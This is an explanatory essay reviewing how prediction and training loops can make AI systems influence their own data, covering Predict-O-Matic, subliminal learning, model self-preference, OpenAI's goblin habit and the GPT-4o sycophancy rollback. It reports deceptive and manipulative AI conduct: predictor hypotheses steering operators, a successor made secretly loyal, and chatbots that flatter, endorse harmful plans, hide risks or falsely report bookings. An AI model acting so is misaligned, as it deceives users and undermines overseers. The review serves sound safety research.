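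To estimate a forecaster's influence, researchers can include the published forecast among the inputs when they predict the outcome. They need a record of the forecasts and a way to separate the forecasts' effect from the effect of the facts they were based on. Randomizing the forecasts can make this possible. In some settings, researchers can also separate the effects if the forecasts take only a few distinct values, or if they depend on the facts in a more complicated way than the outcome does. When every forecast follows smoothly and exactly from the facts, researchers may not be able to tell from the data whether the forecast changed the event or only anticipated it.

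## Rival hypotheses inside a single predictor

In the towns with fuel shortages, an operator had to compare many forecasters before selection could favor one that influenced its own results. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a similar contest can take place inside a single predictor. In his short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the makers of a machine that learns to predict anything people ask about disagree over whether it will manipulate the world. An intern points out that several forecasts might each come true once announced, so the machine must somehow settle on one. A mathematician answers that training only moves forecasts toward past observations, which could just as easily make them cycle without settling. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that nobody else expects. Demski later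 wrote that none of his characters is right and that he was very uncertain himself.

His essay *Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction* (2020) works out the economist's idea for a predictor that follows Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule as an outer loop

Such a predictor has a fixed list of hypotheses, each with its own probabilities for what will happen next, and it publishes their weighted average. When an outcome y arrives, it changes the weight w_h of each hypothesis h:

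w_h ← w_h · P_h(y) / Σ_k w_k · P_k(y)

P_h(y) is the probability that hypothesis h gave to the outcome y. The weights add to 1, so one hypothesis can gain weight only if others lose weight. Updating the weights resembles population-based training with a copying step after every observation. A hypothesis with a weight of 1/1000 corresponds to one learner in a population of 1,000.

Bayes' rule changes a hypothesis's weight according to how well it predicts compared with the others, regardless of how well the predictor does as a whole. Usually this makes no difference, because a hypothesis that beats its rivals contains better information about the world. But Demski imagines that each hypothesis can also write to diagnostic logs, and that the operators pay more attention to the logs of the more probable hypotheses. A hypothesis whose log made the operators more predictable, perhaps by printing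 stock tips, would improve the scores of many hypotheses, so its own weight would hardly change. It would gain much more weight if its log led the operators to do something that no other hypothesis predicted.

Demski compares this to a gene for releasing a toxic gas that harms every member of a species, but the gene's carriers slightly less. Such a gene can keep spreading until the species dies out. In the same way, hypotheses that make events hard for the others to predict could come to dominate the predictor.

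This steering is the opposite of what happened in the towns, where the winning forecaster made shortages easier to predict. Hudson's proof about competing forecasters doesn't cover this case, because one hypothesis gains when its rivals fail to predict an event it causes.

### From 1 in 1,000 to even odds

Suppose that one hypothesis makes an event happen in 80% of rounds and gives it a probability of 90%, while its only rival gives it 50%. Each time the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each time it fails to happen, the rule multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The expected change in the logarithm of the odds is

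0.8 · ln 1.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 ≈ 0.148

Odds of 1 to 1,000 are 6.91 below even on this scale, so the hypothesis takes about 47 rounds on average to reach even odds. Luck matters a lot, because the change in a single round has a standard deviation of 0.88. The hypothesis needs roughly 175 rounds for a 95% chance of having reached even odds.

The predictor's performance improves in this example. If the event originally had a 50% chance of happening, the predictor's average log loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.54 once the meddling hypothesis has nearly all the weight.

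The outcome is worse if the event used to be predictable. Suppose it happened in 2% of rounds, and every hypothesis gave it a 2% probability. Then one hypothesis starts to make it happen in half of all rounds and forecasts 50%. Its expected advantage is 1.27 per round, so it catches up with its rivals in about six rounds. But the predictor's log loss rises from 0.10 to 0.69, even after it has fully adopted the winning hypothesis.

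### A hypothesis with little weight has little influence

Both examples assume that a hypothesis can change events while it has almost no weight. In the first, a weight of 1/1000 moves the published forecast from 50% to 50.04%, which nobody would notice. The same problem arises with Demski's logs, because the operators pay little attention to improbable hypotheses.

If influence instead grows in proportion to the meddling hypothesis's weight w, the event has a probability of 0.5 + 0.3w. A forecast of 90% beats one of 50% only if the event happens in more than 73% of rounds, so the meddling hypothesis would need over three quarters of the weight before it gained anything. At a weight of 1/1000, it loses about 0.51 nats per round on average, which halves its odds in less than two rounds. A subtler hypothesis that forecast exactly the probability its influence produces would gain on average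 in every round, but so slowly at first that it would need about 2.8 million rounds to match its rival's weight.

A rival that learns is another obstacle for the meddling hypothesis. Suppose the meddling hypothesis has its full influence from the start, while the rival begins at 50% and updates its forecast from past outcomes using Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. Measured by the average logarithm of the odds, the meddling hypothesis improves from 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 700. Its odds return to their starting value after about 25 rounds and then keep falling, because it keeps assigning 90% to an event that happens 80% of the time.

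Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that acts on one model of the world and switches to a competing model when the competitor fits the data sufficiently better. Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible competitor only if acting on it can lead to a self-confirming equilibrium, where its forecasts exactly match what the agent then observes. For example, extremely pessimistic investors stay out of the stock market, so they never see the returns that would prove them wrong, whereas extreme optimists trade and gradually learn. The agent must also start with firm beliefs close to the equilibrium. If its beliefs are more spread out, some competing model is guaranteed to displace the wrong one.

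The agent's current model determines the agent's actions, and so the data the agent sees. An obscure hypothesis doesn't have this influence, so influence on the data seems more likely to keep a dominant hypothesis in place than to make an obscure one dominant.

### A predictor that does not model itself

Two days after Demski's story appeared, John Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor would not produce self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Maxwell wrote that current learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. His example is a stock analyst who thinks that Acme's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that readers would sell and make the forecast false, and so looks for a column that would remain true after publication. Ordinary prediction does not require this extra search.

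Evan Hubinger objected that a network trained on enough data about itself would have to represent how it makes predictions. The simplest way to do this would be to reuse the machinery that already makes them, which would give the network a model of itself. Maxwell answered that the training data usually contain no information about the network.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that if developers scored the predictor on events that occurred after it had announced its forecasts, training would favor a predictor that took its own effects into account. Maxwell replied that this was closer to reinforcement learning and that he had meant training on recorded examples. Finnveden agreed that training on recorded examples was probably safe, but thought developers might use the other method and still believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

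Both are largely right about their own case, although gradient descent on live data can lead a model to a forecast that comes true even if the model doesn't represent its own effects, as retraining did in the first town. Finnveden also proposed an algorithm that changes its weights at random, with larger changes when its forecasts are more wrong. The weights would keep changing until the forecasts came true, so a single model can undergo a kind of selection if it is trained by trial and error.

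Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter who showed how a crude belief about the predictor could confirm itself. Suppose the predictor believes that a metal box on a desk always announces whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The box is the predictor, but the predictor doesn't represent this fact. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The predictor calculates that a low figure would discourage them from securing the records and lead them to buy paper and paperclips instead, so it expects the box to announce that figure. This makes the low figure accurate, so the predictor gives it, and the belief about the box is correct. This is a self-confirming equilibrium of Ba's kind, but the commenter doesn't explain why a predictor would form such a strange belief.

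### Patterns that nobody searched for

Demski answers Maxwell with an example that doesn't need a strange belief, in which a person often asks the predictor what they are going to do and tends to do what it predicts. Suppose a man orders tea on 60% of days and coffee on the rest. Every morning the predictor names the more likely drink. He follows the prediction on half the days and his habit on the other half, so tea's share rises to 80%. If 80% becomes his new habit, the share rises to 90%, and then to 95%.

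Each forecast of tea produces data that train the predictor to forecast tea again, even though the predictor learned only from what the man did. Demski attributes the optimization to the predictor and its user together. He adds that a predictor that learned how this process unfolds might forecast its end point immediately.

Such patterns don't always favor the outcome that is easiest to predict. An earlier essay, *predictors as agents*, argued that a predictor would choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast scored best, but an update withdraws the argument. Suppose a predictor announces A 70% of the time and B 30%, and whatever it announces happens. The data then also contain 70% A and 30% B, so training creates no pressure to change the proportions, even if B is much easier to predict in detail.

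If one self-fulfilling prediction is slightly more reliable than another, its share of the predictions grows. In a comment on Maxwell's essay, Vanessa Kosoy describes a case where B always follows a prediction of B, but A follows a prediction of A only 99% of the time, with B happening otherwise. The data always contain slightly more B than the predictor announced, so it eventually predicts only B. This can be extremely slow. A learner that averages all its past observations needs about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many observations to halve A's share. A learner with a fixed step size of 0.01 takes about 7,000 rounds on average to do the same, which a real system could easily run.

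### Does a neural network contain rivals?

Demski himself warned that gradient descent adjusts one hypothesis instead of weighing many. He suggested that the argument might still apply because of the lottery ticket hypothesis. This is the idea that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task almost as well on their own. If training mostly strengthens the good subnetworks and weakens the bad ones, the subnetworks might compete as Bayesian hypotheses do.

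Gradient descent assigns credit differently, however. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two parts, 0.9 and 0.5, each with a weight of one half, and the right answer is 0.8. The network outputs 0.7, which is too low, so gradient descent raises both weights, in the ratio 9 to 5. The second part gains weight, although it is further from the right answer than the first, because this helps correct the whole network's error. The calculation does not use each part's accuracy as a separate forecaster.

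Engineers can build something closer to a Bayesian mixture by training separate forecasters together with a gate that sets their weights. Gradient descent then shifts weight to the forecaster that gave the outcome the higher probability. But with a standard gate (a softmax trained on the log loss), the shift is also proportional to the weight the forecaster already has. With a step size of 1, the hypothesis from the first example would need more than 1,000 rounds, instead of 47, to catch up, even if it had its full influence from the start.

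The best evidence that ordinary networks behave like mixtures comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on three kinds of task. In one, each sequence was a series of balls drawn from an urn, and the network had to predict the next ball. They compared the networks with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the urn is one of those used in training, and the generalizing predictor allows for any urn and predicts mainly from counts of the balls seen so far.

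A weighted average of the generalizing and memorizing predictors matched the networks' predictions almost perfectly throughout training. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the weights from each predictor's loss and complexity, fitting three numbers and using no information from inside the networks. When the number of training urns was moderately large, the networks first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one, because with more training the memorizing predictor's lower loss outweighed its greater complexity.

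This supports the mixture picture as a description of behavior, but it doesn't show that a network contains two separate parts that compete for credit. Other work suggests that such parts overlap. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label a handwritten character after seeing two labeled examples. The network first learned to copy the label of the matching example. Later it relied on its memory of which label belonged to which character and used the examples only to find that label.

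These strategies compete, since they give different answers when the researchers swap the labels. But both use the same components in the second layer, and the change from one to the other happens almost entirely in the first layer. The copying strategy could emerge quickly only because the slower, memory-based strategy was developing at the same time. Unlike in a Bayesian mixture, training that strengthens one strategy can therefore also build parts that the other needs.

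Even when parts of a network do compete, the winners aren't necessarily those with the most influence on the data. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Such a network can arrange the numbers in many circles, and traces of all of them are present before training. Only three to five circles usually survive, mostly those that begin with a strong signal or grow quickly at first. The survivors also depend on one another, because a single circle couldn't solve the task, while three together brought the loss close to zero.

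In all three studies, the training data did not depend on the network's outputs, so no strategy could gain by changing the data. Researchers could change this in the urn experiment by letting the network's forecasts affect which urns appear next. If a network that leaned toward memorizing then received more of the urns it remembered, they could test whether a small early lead for one strategy grows into lasting dominance.

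## Language models trained on text that earlier models wrote

In the urn experiment, the network's predictions couldn't change which balls came next. Most of a language model's training is similar. In this stage, called pretraining, developers train the model to predict each next word in an archive of text. If the text is older than the model, the model's predictions can't have influenced it, so the training is consequence-blind, as the essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out.

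Training on a fixed archive protects better than a myopic loss alone. Models can't influence the archive, so an outer loop that compares them on it has no hidden incentive to reveal. But this protection depends on when the text was written, and developers now train new models partly on text that older models wrote.

### Planning ahead within a text

Consequence-blind training can still produce a model that plans. A transformer's calculations at one word remain available when it predicts later words, and gradient descent adjusts those calculations to improve predictions across the whole text. A model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving the tower's location even though the next word is probably "is". If its capacity is limited, it may predict the next word slightly less accurately in order to predict later words better.

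The essay describes an informal test that blocked this kind of preparation in transformers. Blocking it reduced performance slightly at 117 million parameters and by more as model size increased to 1.5 billion, but no figures were published.

None of this rewards a model for steering text toward topics it finds easier to continue. If a text says "My favorite city is Lisbon" and the model guesses "Paris" instead of "Lisbon" for that reason, the rest of the text is still about Lisbon.

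### How an old model's habit reaches a new one

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, about one in four crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Developers also deliberately use their own models to generate training examples.

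The text is fixed while a new model trains on it, so gradient descent does not reward the older model for influencing its successor. But the new model can still learn the older model's habits from the text. Population-based training copied weights, so it passed on a winning learner's habits intact. Here, a habit has to appear in text that someone publishes or reuses, that text has to pass the developers' filters, and the new model has to learn the habit from it.

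A rough calculation shows how hard this is. Let η be the fraction of the new model's training text that comes from its predecessor, and h the factor by which selection raises the habit's share of that text. Suppose the habit is rare, the other training text never contains it, and each model produces it as often as it appears in the model's training text. Each generation then multiplies the habit's frequency by ηh, so the habit spreads if ηh is above 1 and dies out if ηh is below 1. If a quarter of the training text comes from the predecessor, selection has to make the habit more than four times as common in that quarter for it to spread.

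### What selection can do to a rare habit

The theory of selected outputs goes back to Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating case is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. The user enlarges a favorite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In their model, a user who sees K outputs picks output x with probability

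e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K outputs)

where r(x) is how much people like it. They prove that if each new model trains only on the picks, the average of e^r rises every round until only the best-liked kind of output remains.

For very large K, t rounds of this process give the same result as a standard method of training on human ratings, with a penalty for departing from the original model that shrinks as 1/t. The trainers only need to keep the favorites, without seeing any ratings.

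Mixing in other data weakens the effect considerably. Suppose 1% of human-written texts contain a certain turn of phrase, and that users who compare two outputs prefer the one with the phrase 60% of the time. For a rare phrase h is then 1.2. If the rest of the training text stays human-written, the formula of Ferbach and colleagues gives these long-run results:

| Training text taken from selected outputs | Outputs that end up with the phrase |
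|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 75% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% |

The jump comes at 83%, where ηh passes 1. Even with no human text, the phrase takes about 25 generations to go from 1% to half of all outputs.

Stronger preferences lower the threshold, but not below 1/K when a user picks one output out of K. That choice can multiply a habit's share by at most K, so a habit can't sustain itself this way when η is below 1/K. With four pictures to choose from, the limit is one quarter. Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee that the model stays close to its reference data also holds when η is below 1/K.

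That is close to the current share of AI text on the web. But the web's AI text comes from many different models, much of it never went through a choice among four, and no habit wins every time. Selection alone therefore seems too weak to sustain most habits through web pretraining. It is more likely to sustain them in the later stages of training, because developers can fill those stages mostly with model-written examples.

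Two extensions are less reassuring. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), people's tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. Without outside data, any output with a large enough early lead takes over permanently. With enough outside data, there is only one possible end point, regardless of early leads. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers people who choose outputs maliciously, and finds that adding a limited amount of real data isn't enough to undo the damage.

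### Filters that favor text by models

Selection also happens when developers filter their data, and some common filters favor model-written text. *Gaperon* (2025) describes the filter behind DCLM, a widely used web corpus. Its developers trained it to select text that resembles either high-scoring posts from a forum for simple explanations or model-generated instructions, so it presumably favors web pages that read like a chatbot's training examples.

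Style affects other filters too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles. This got about 7% of them past a popular educational-quality filter that would otherwise have rejected them.

Developers increasingly use language models as graders, and these models tend to rank their own writing too high. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this tendency on medical answers and found it in every judge model tested. Some of the high self-rankings reflect the quality of the answers. Claude Opus placed its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but outside judges also ranked Opus first. The Qwen models show the bias more clearly, since each ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

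How much this helps a model's text get through a filter depends on the filter's design. Terra, one of the two GPT judges, ranked its own answer above 93.7% of competitors but scored it 0.75 points lower than other judges did, apparently because it grades everything strictly. A developer who kept the top tenth of Terra's ranking would therefore keep a lot of Terra's text, while one who kept everything above a fixed score might discard much of it.

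*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that a judge model's bias toward its own text extends to text from models in the same family and from models that behave similarly. Models may favor their own text partly because they recognize it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier work in which models that were better at identifying their own text also favored it more.

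*Preference Leakage* (2025) comes closest to showing inheritance between models. It found that models acting as judges favor student models trained on text from the judge or a related model. A developer who uses one model both to generate training data and to choose between candidates therefore gives an advantage to whichever candidate picked up more of that model's habits. If the winner becomes the next generator and judge, the process can repeat.

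A model that grades training text can pass on a trait even when it wrote none of that text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a selection method by Aden-Ali and colleagues, which starts from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A model scores each pair twice, once normally and once with an instruction that gives it a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The method keeps the pairs where the instruction most strengthens the model's lean toward the preferred answer. Student models trained on these pairs became more sycophantic than those trained on a random selection, even when the student and the grader were different models.

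That selection was deliberate. The mechanism doesn't depend on anyone intending it, but whether an ordinary quality grader passes on its own traits at a noticeable rate is a separate question.

### Learning a preference for cats from numbers

Some habits pass to a new model through text that doesn't visibly contain them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything besides numbers and train a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. The student may then name the cat as its favorite animal.

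A network with two weights, u and v, shows how this is possible. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on u + v, while its preference for cats depends on v alone. Both weights start at 0. The teacher's v is then raised to 0.1, which also shifts its numbers by 0.1. Training a student from the same starting weights to match those numbers raises both of its weights equally, to 0.05 each. The student's numbers now match the teacher's, and its preference for cats has shifted half as far as the teacher's did.

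*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the general condition. Let d be the direction in which the teacher's weights moved (as a vector of length 1), ε how far they moved, and δ a small update to the student. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · d)

If the update points even partly in the teacher's direction, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. In the example, the squared distance falls from 0.010 to 0.005. The argument relies on the student and teacher sharing a starting point, because in a different network the numbers might depend on weights that have nothing to do with cats.

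Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, which suggested that only copies of the same base model were at risk. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small open models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The control students had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

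| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but sharing one makes a very large difference when the training data is plain numbers. The strongest transfer between different models also tended to require long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

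Developers often train the student on the teacher's probability for every possible next word, which gives it more information than finished text does. With this method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs that shared a base model. This result matters mainly for companies that train one model directly from another, since web pages don't include those probabilities.

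Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable weights to a frozen model. In one test, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in about 50% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training. With no opening instruction, this fell to about 13%, not far above the original model's 9%. They saw no transfer when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did see transfer that way, so LoRA can't be the full explanation. The sensitivity to context is a more serious limit on how far an accidental trait would spread.

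Ordinary prose may transmit more than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that, under particular conditions, normal-looking text can pass positive feelings about subjects as varied as New York City and Stalin between model families. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that the traits a student model picks up depend on both the model that generated the data and the prompts that model received.

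To persist over many generations, a habit also has to be copied fairly accurately. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a teacher's trait can produce a different, related trait in the student. If this happened in each generation, a lineage of models might keep changing without preserving any one trait.

### Text about how AI behaves

Later models can also learn about an earlier model's conduct from explicit accounts written by people or other models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added stories, articles and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up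 about 1% of the training text. One version got documents in which the AI systems behaved badly, and the other got documents in which they behaved well. Six existing language models wrote the added documents.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option before any safety training.

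| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about good behavior | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI shapes models' behavior, at least on multiple-choice questions. The good examples had a far stronger effect than the bad ones, which did not change behavior outside the scenarios they covered.

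The advantage of good examples over ordinary text persisted after later training for helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples picked the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

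Misconduct can perpetuate itself this way only if a misbehaving model leads to more text about misbehaving AI, and that text makes the next model misbehave about as much. Tice and colleagues tested only the second step, in a small model with one training run per condition, and found a weak effect for bad behavior. A cycle of good behavior looks easier to start, especially since developers can write the text themselves.

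### Lost variety, stronger biases and habits that spread

Retraining on model outputs can cause different problems that are easy to confuse. One is loss of diversity, which can happen by chance even when nothing favors some outputs over others. If a phrase occurs in one document out of 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents misses it 37% of the time, and a model that learned only from that sample would never use it. Researchers have repeatedly seen models deteriorate when each generation trains only on the previous one's outputs. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025) objects that no real developer throws away all the human data, and that people add information when they select or correct a model's outputs. This seems right about the deterioration, but the information that selection adds includes the selectors' biases.

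Ferbach and colleagues saw such a bias grow in an image generator. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, and a classifier's scores determined which 2,500 became the next training set. When the score was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. When the score was its confidence in *any* category, the mix still became increasingly uneven, because some categories are easier to be confident about. The mix stayed roughly even when two thirds of the training pictures were real.

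These pictures also spread because of what they showed, which is selection for outputs that get copied. But the researchers built the selector and kept it fixed. Evidence from a real pipeline would be a habit becoming more common because it made a model's text more likely to enter the next model's training data.

The nearest public example is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which recounts how the company's models began to use goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The company traced this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Its responses used the word almost 80 times as often as other responses did. A reward meant to encourage a playful style had been scoring answers with creature words higher than answers to the same task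 without them.

As the model mentioned goblins more often under the Nerdy instruction, its mentions without the instruction rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which rewarded outputs become training data and make the next model more likely to repeat the habit. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had.

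This is good evidence that a real pipeline amplified a bias nobody wanted, but weaker evidence that mentions of goblins spread because later models trained on earlier models' answers. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have affected it. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without the reused examples, or said whether creature words made an answer more likely to be reused.

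OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Filtering by word works for a habit that consists of words, but it could not have helped in the cat experiments, where the researchers had already deleted everything except the numbers.

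## Chatbots chosen by how users respond

OpenAI's staff designed the reward that filled ChatGPT's answers with goblins, but users can also supply a reward by rating replies. Companies also use people's behavior to help decide which version of a chatbot to release. In this outer loop, a company typically trains several candidates, gives each to a different group of users, and releases the one with the best metrics. If those metrics include return visits, the comparison rewards a candidate for changing who comes back and what they ask for, even if training scored each reply on its own.

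Suppose a company gives 10,000 people a plain chatbot and another 10,000 a warmer one. In each group, 8,000 people want help with tasks and 2,000 mainly want companionship. The next day, half of the plain chatbot's users return. Of the warmer chatbot's users, 48% of those who want help with tasks return, as do 70% of those who mainly want companionship.

| | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Returning users with tasks | 4,000 | 3,840 |
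| Returning users who want company | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| All returning users | 5,000 | 5,240 |
| Share who want company | 20% | 27% |

The company releases the warmer chatbot, and this changes the next round of training. Suppose people who want company approve of 80% of warm replies and 60% of plain ones, while people with tasks approve of 50% of warm replies and 55% of plain ones. In the original audience, warm and plain replies both get 56% approval, so training on approval would favor neither. In the new audience, warm replies get 58.0% and plain ones 56.3%. A myopic loss now favors warmth because the earlier release decision changed whose ratings it uses.

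### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented release decision of this kind concerns GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company withdrew it within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two public accounts, attributes the behavior to the company's focus on short-term feedback.

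OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several already used in training. The update also included changes to memory and to the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

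The offline evaluations, which don't involve live users, generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

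OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

### Which numbers decided the release

OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as evidence from its A/B tests, but doesn't say how much each counted in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

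Engineers had created many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out in the user test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy, so some staff had recognized the problem even if the formal testing didn't flag it.

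HH won on return visits, but it also won on immediate preference, and the reporting doesn't establish that the return visits changed the decision. The case for selection on long-term influence would be much stronger if users had preferred another candidate's replies and OpenAI had chosen HH only because more people came back to it. OpenAI hasn't published the candidates' separate results.

The company then went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because returning to an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding. GG's flattery seems to have survived the rollback as a winning learner's quirks survive in population-based training (PBT).

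OpenAI continued to track whether people return to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly, which it described in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) as a sign that the product is useful. It also said that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about how long they stay.

That is a reasonable inference for most products, but people also return to things they have come to depend on. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. But it does mean that return visits could rise for reasons a company wouldn't want.

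In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that two months later, an internal memo from Altman called for "better use of user signals" and a place at the top of LM Arena. On this public leaderboard, people choose between two models' answers to the same prompt, so it measures immediate appeal but not whether users return.

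### Flattery without an outer loop

A simpler explanation for the flattery itself is that users often give a thumbs-up to a flattering reply as soon as they read it, and training on those ratings makes such replies more likely. This can happen without comparing models or rewarding a reply for what the user does the next day. Consistent with this, OpenAI's teams concluded, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

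This explanation may also account for GG, which was sycophantic before the April update added the new thumbs signal, because OpenAI was already training on users' preferences in another form. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used the users' choices to train updates to GPT-4o.

Experiments confirm that direct training is enough. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated its replies as those users might, and the researchers trained it on the replies rated especially good or bad.

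One set of conversations involved people who wanted approval for harmful plans, such as taking drugs or stealing. Each conversation ended after a single reply, and the researchers had generated the opening situations in advance, so the chatbot couldn't gain anything by changing who came back or what they asked. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging the harmful plans anyway. When only 2% of users rewarded this behavior, the chatbot learned to recognize them and still gave the others appropriate advice.

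(Williams and colleagues evaluated the version from the round with the highest reward, which is a small outer loop. But the harmful behavior had already been growing more extreme from round to round.)

Adding safety examples did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. In another scenario, a booking tool failed and the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. Filtering the training data with a second model stopped these lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

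In another scenario, the chatbot could raise its later ratings by changing what the user did. The user asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, then acted on the advice and rated the rest of the conversation. Users who took the risk had a good experience in the simulation, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. The model steered the user within a single conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

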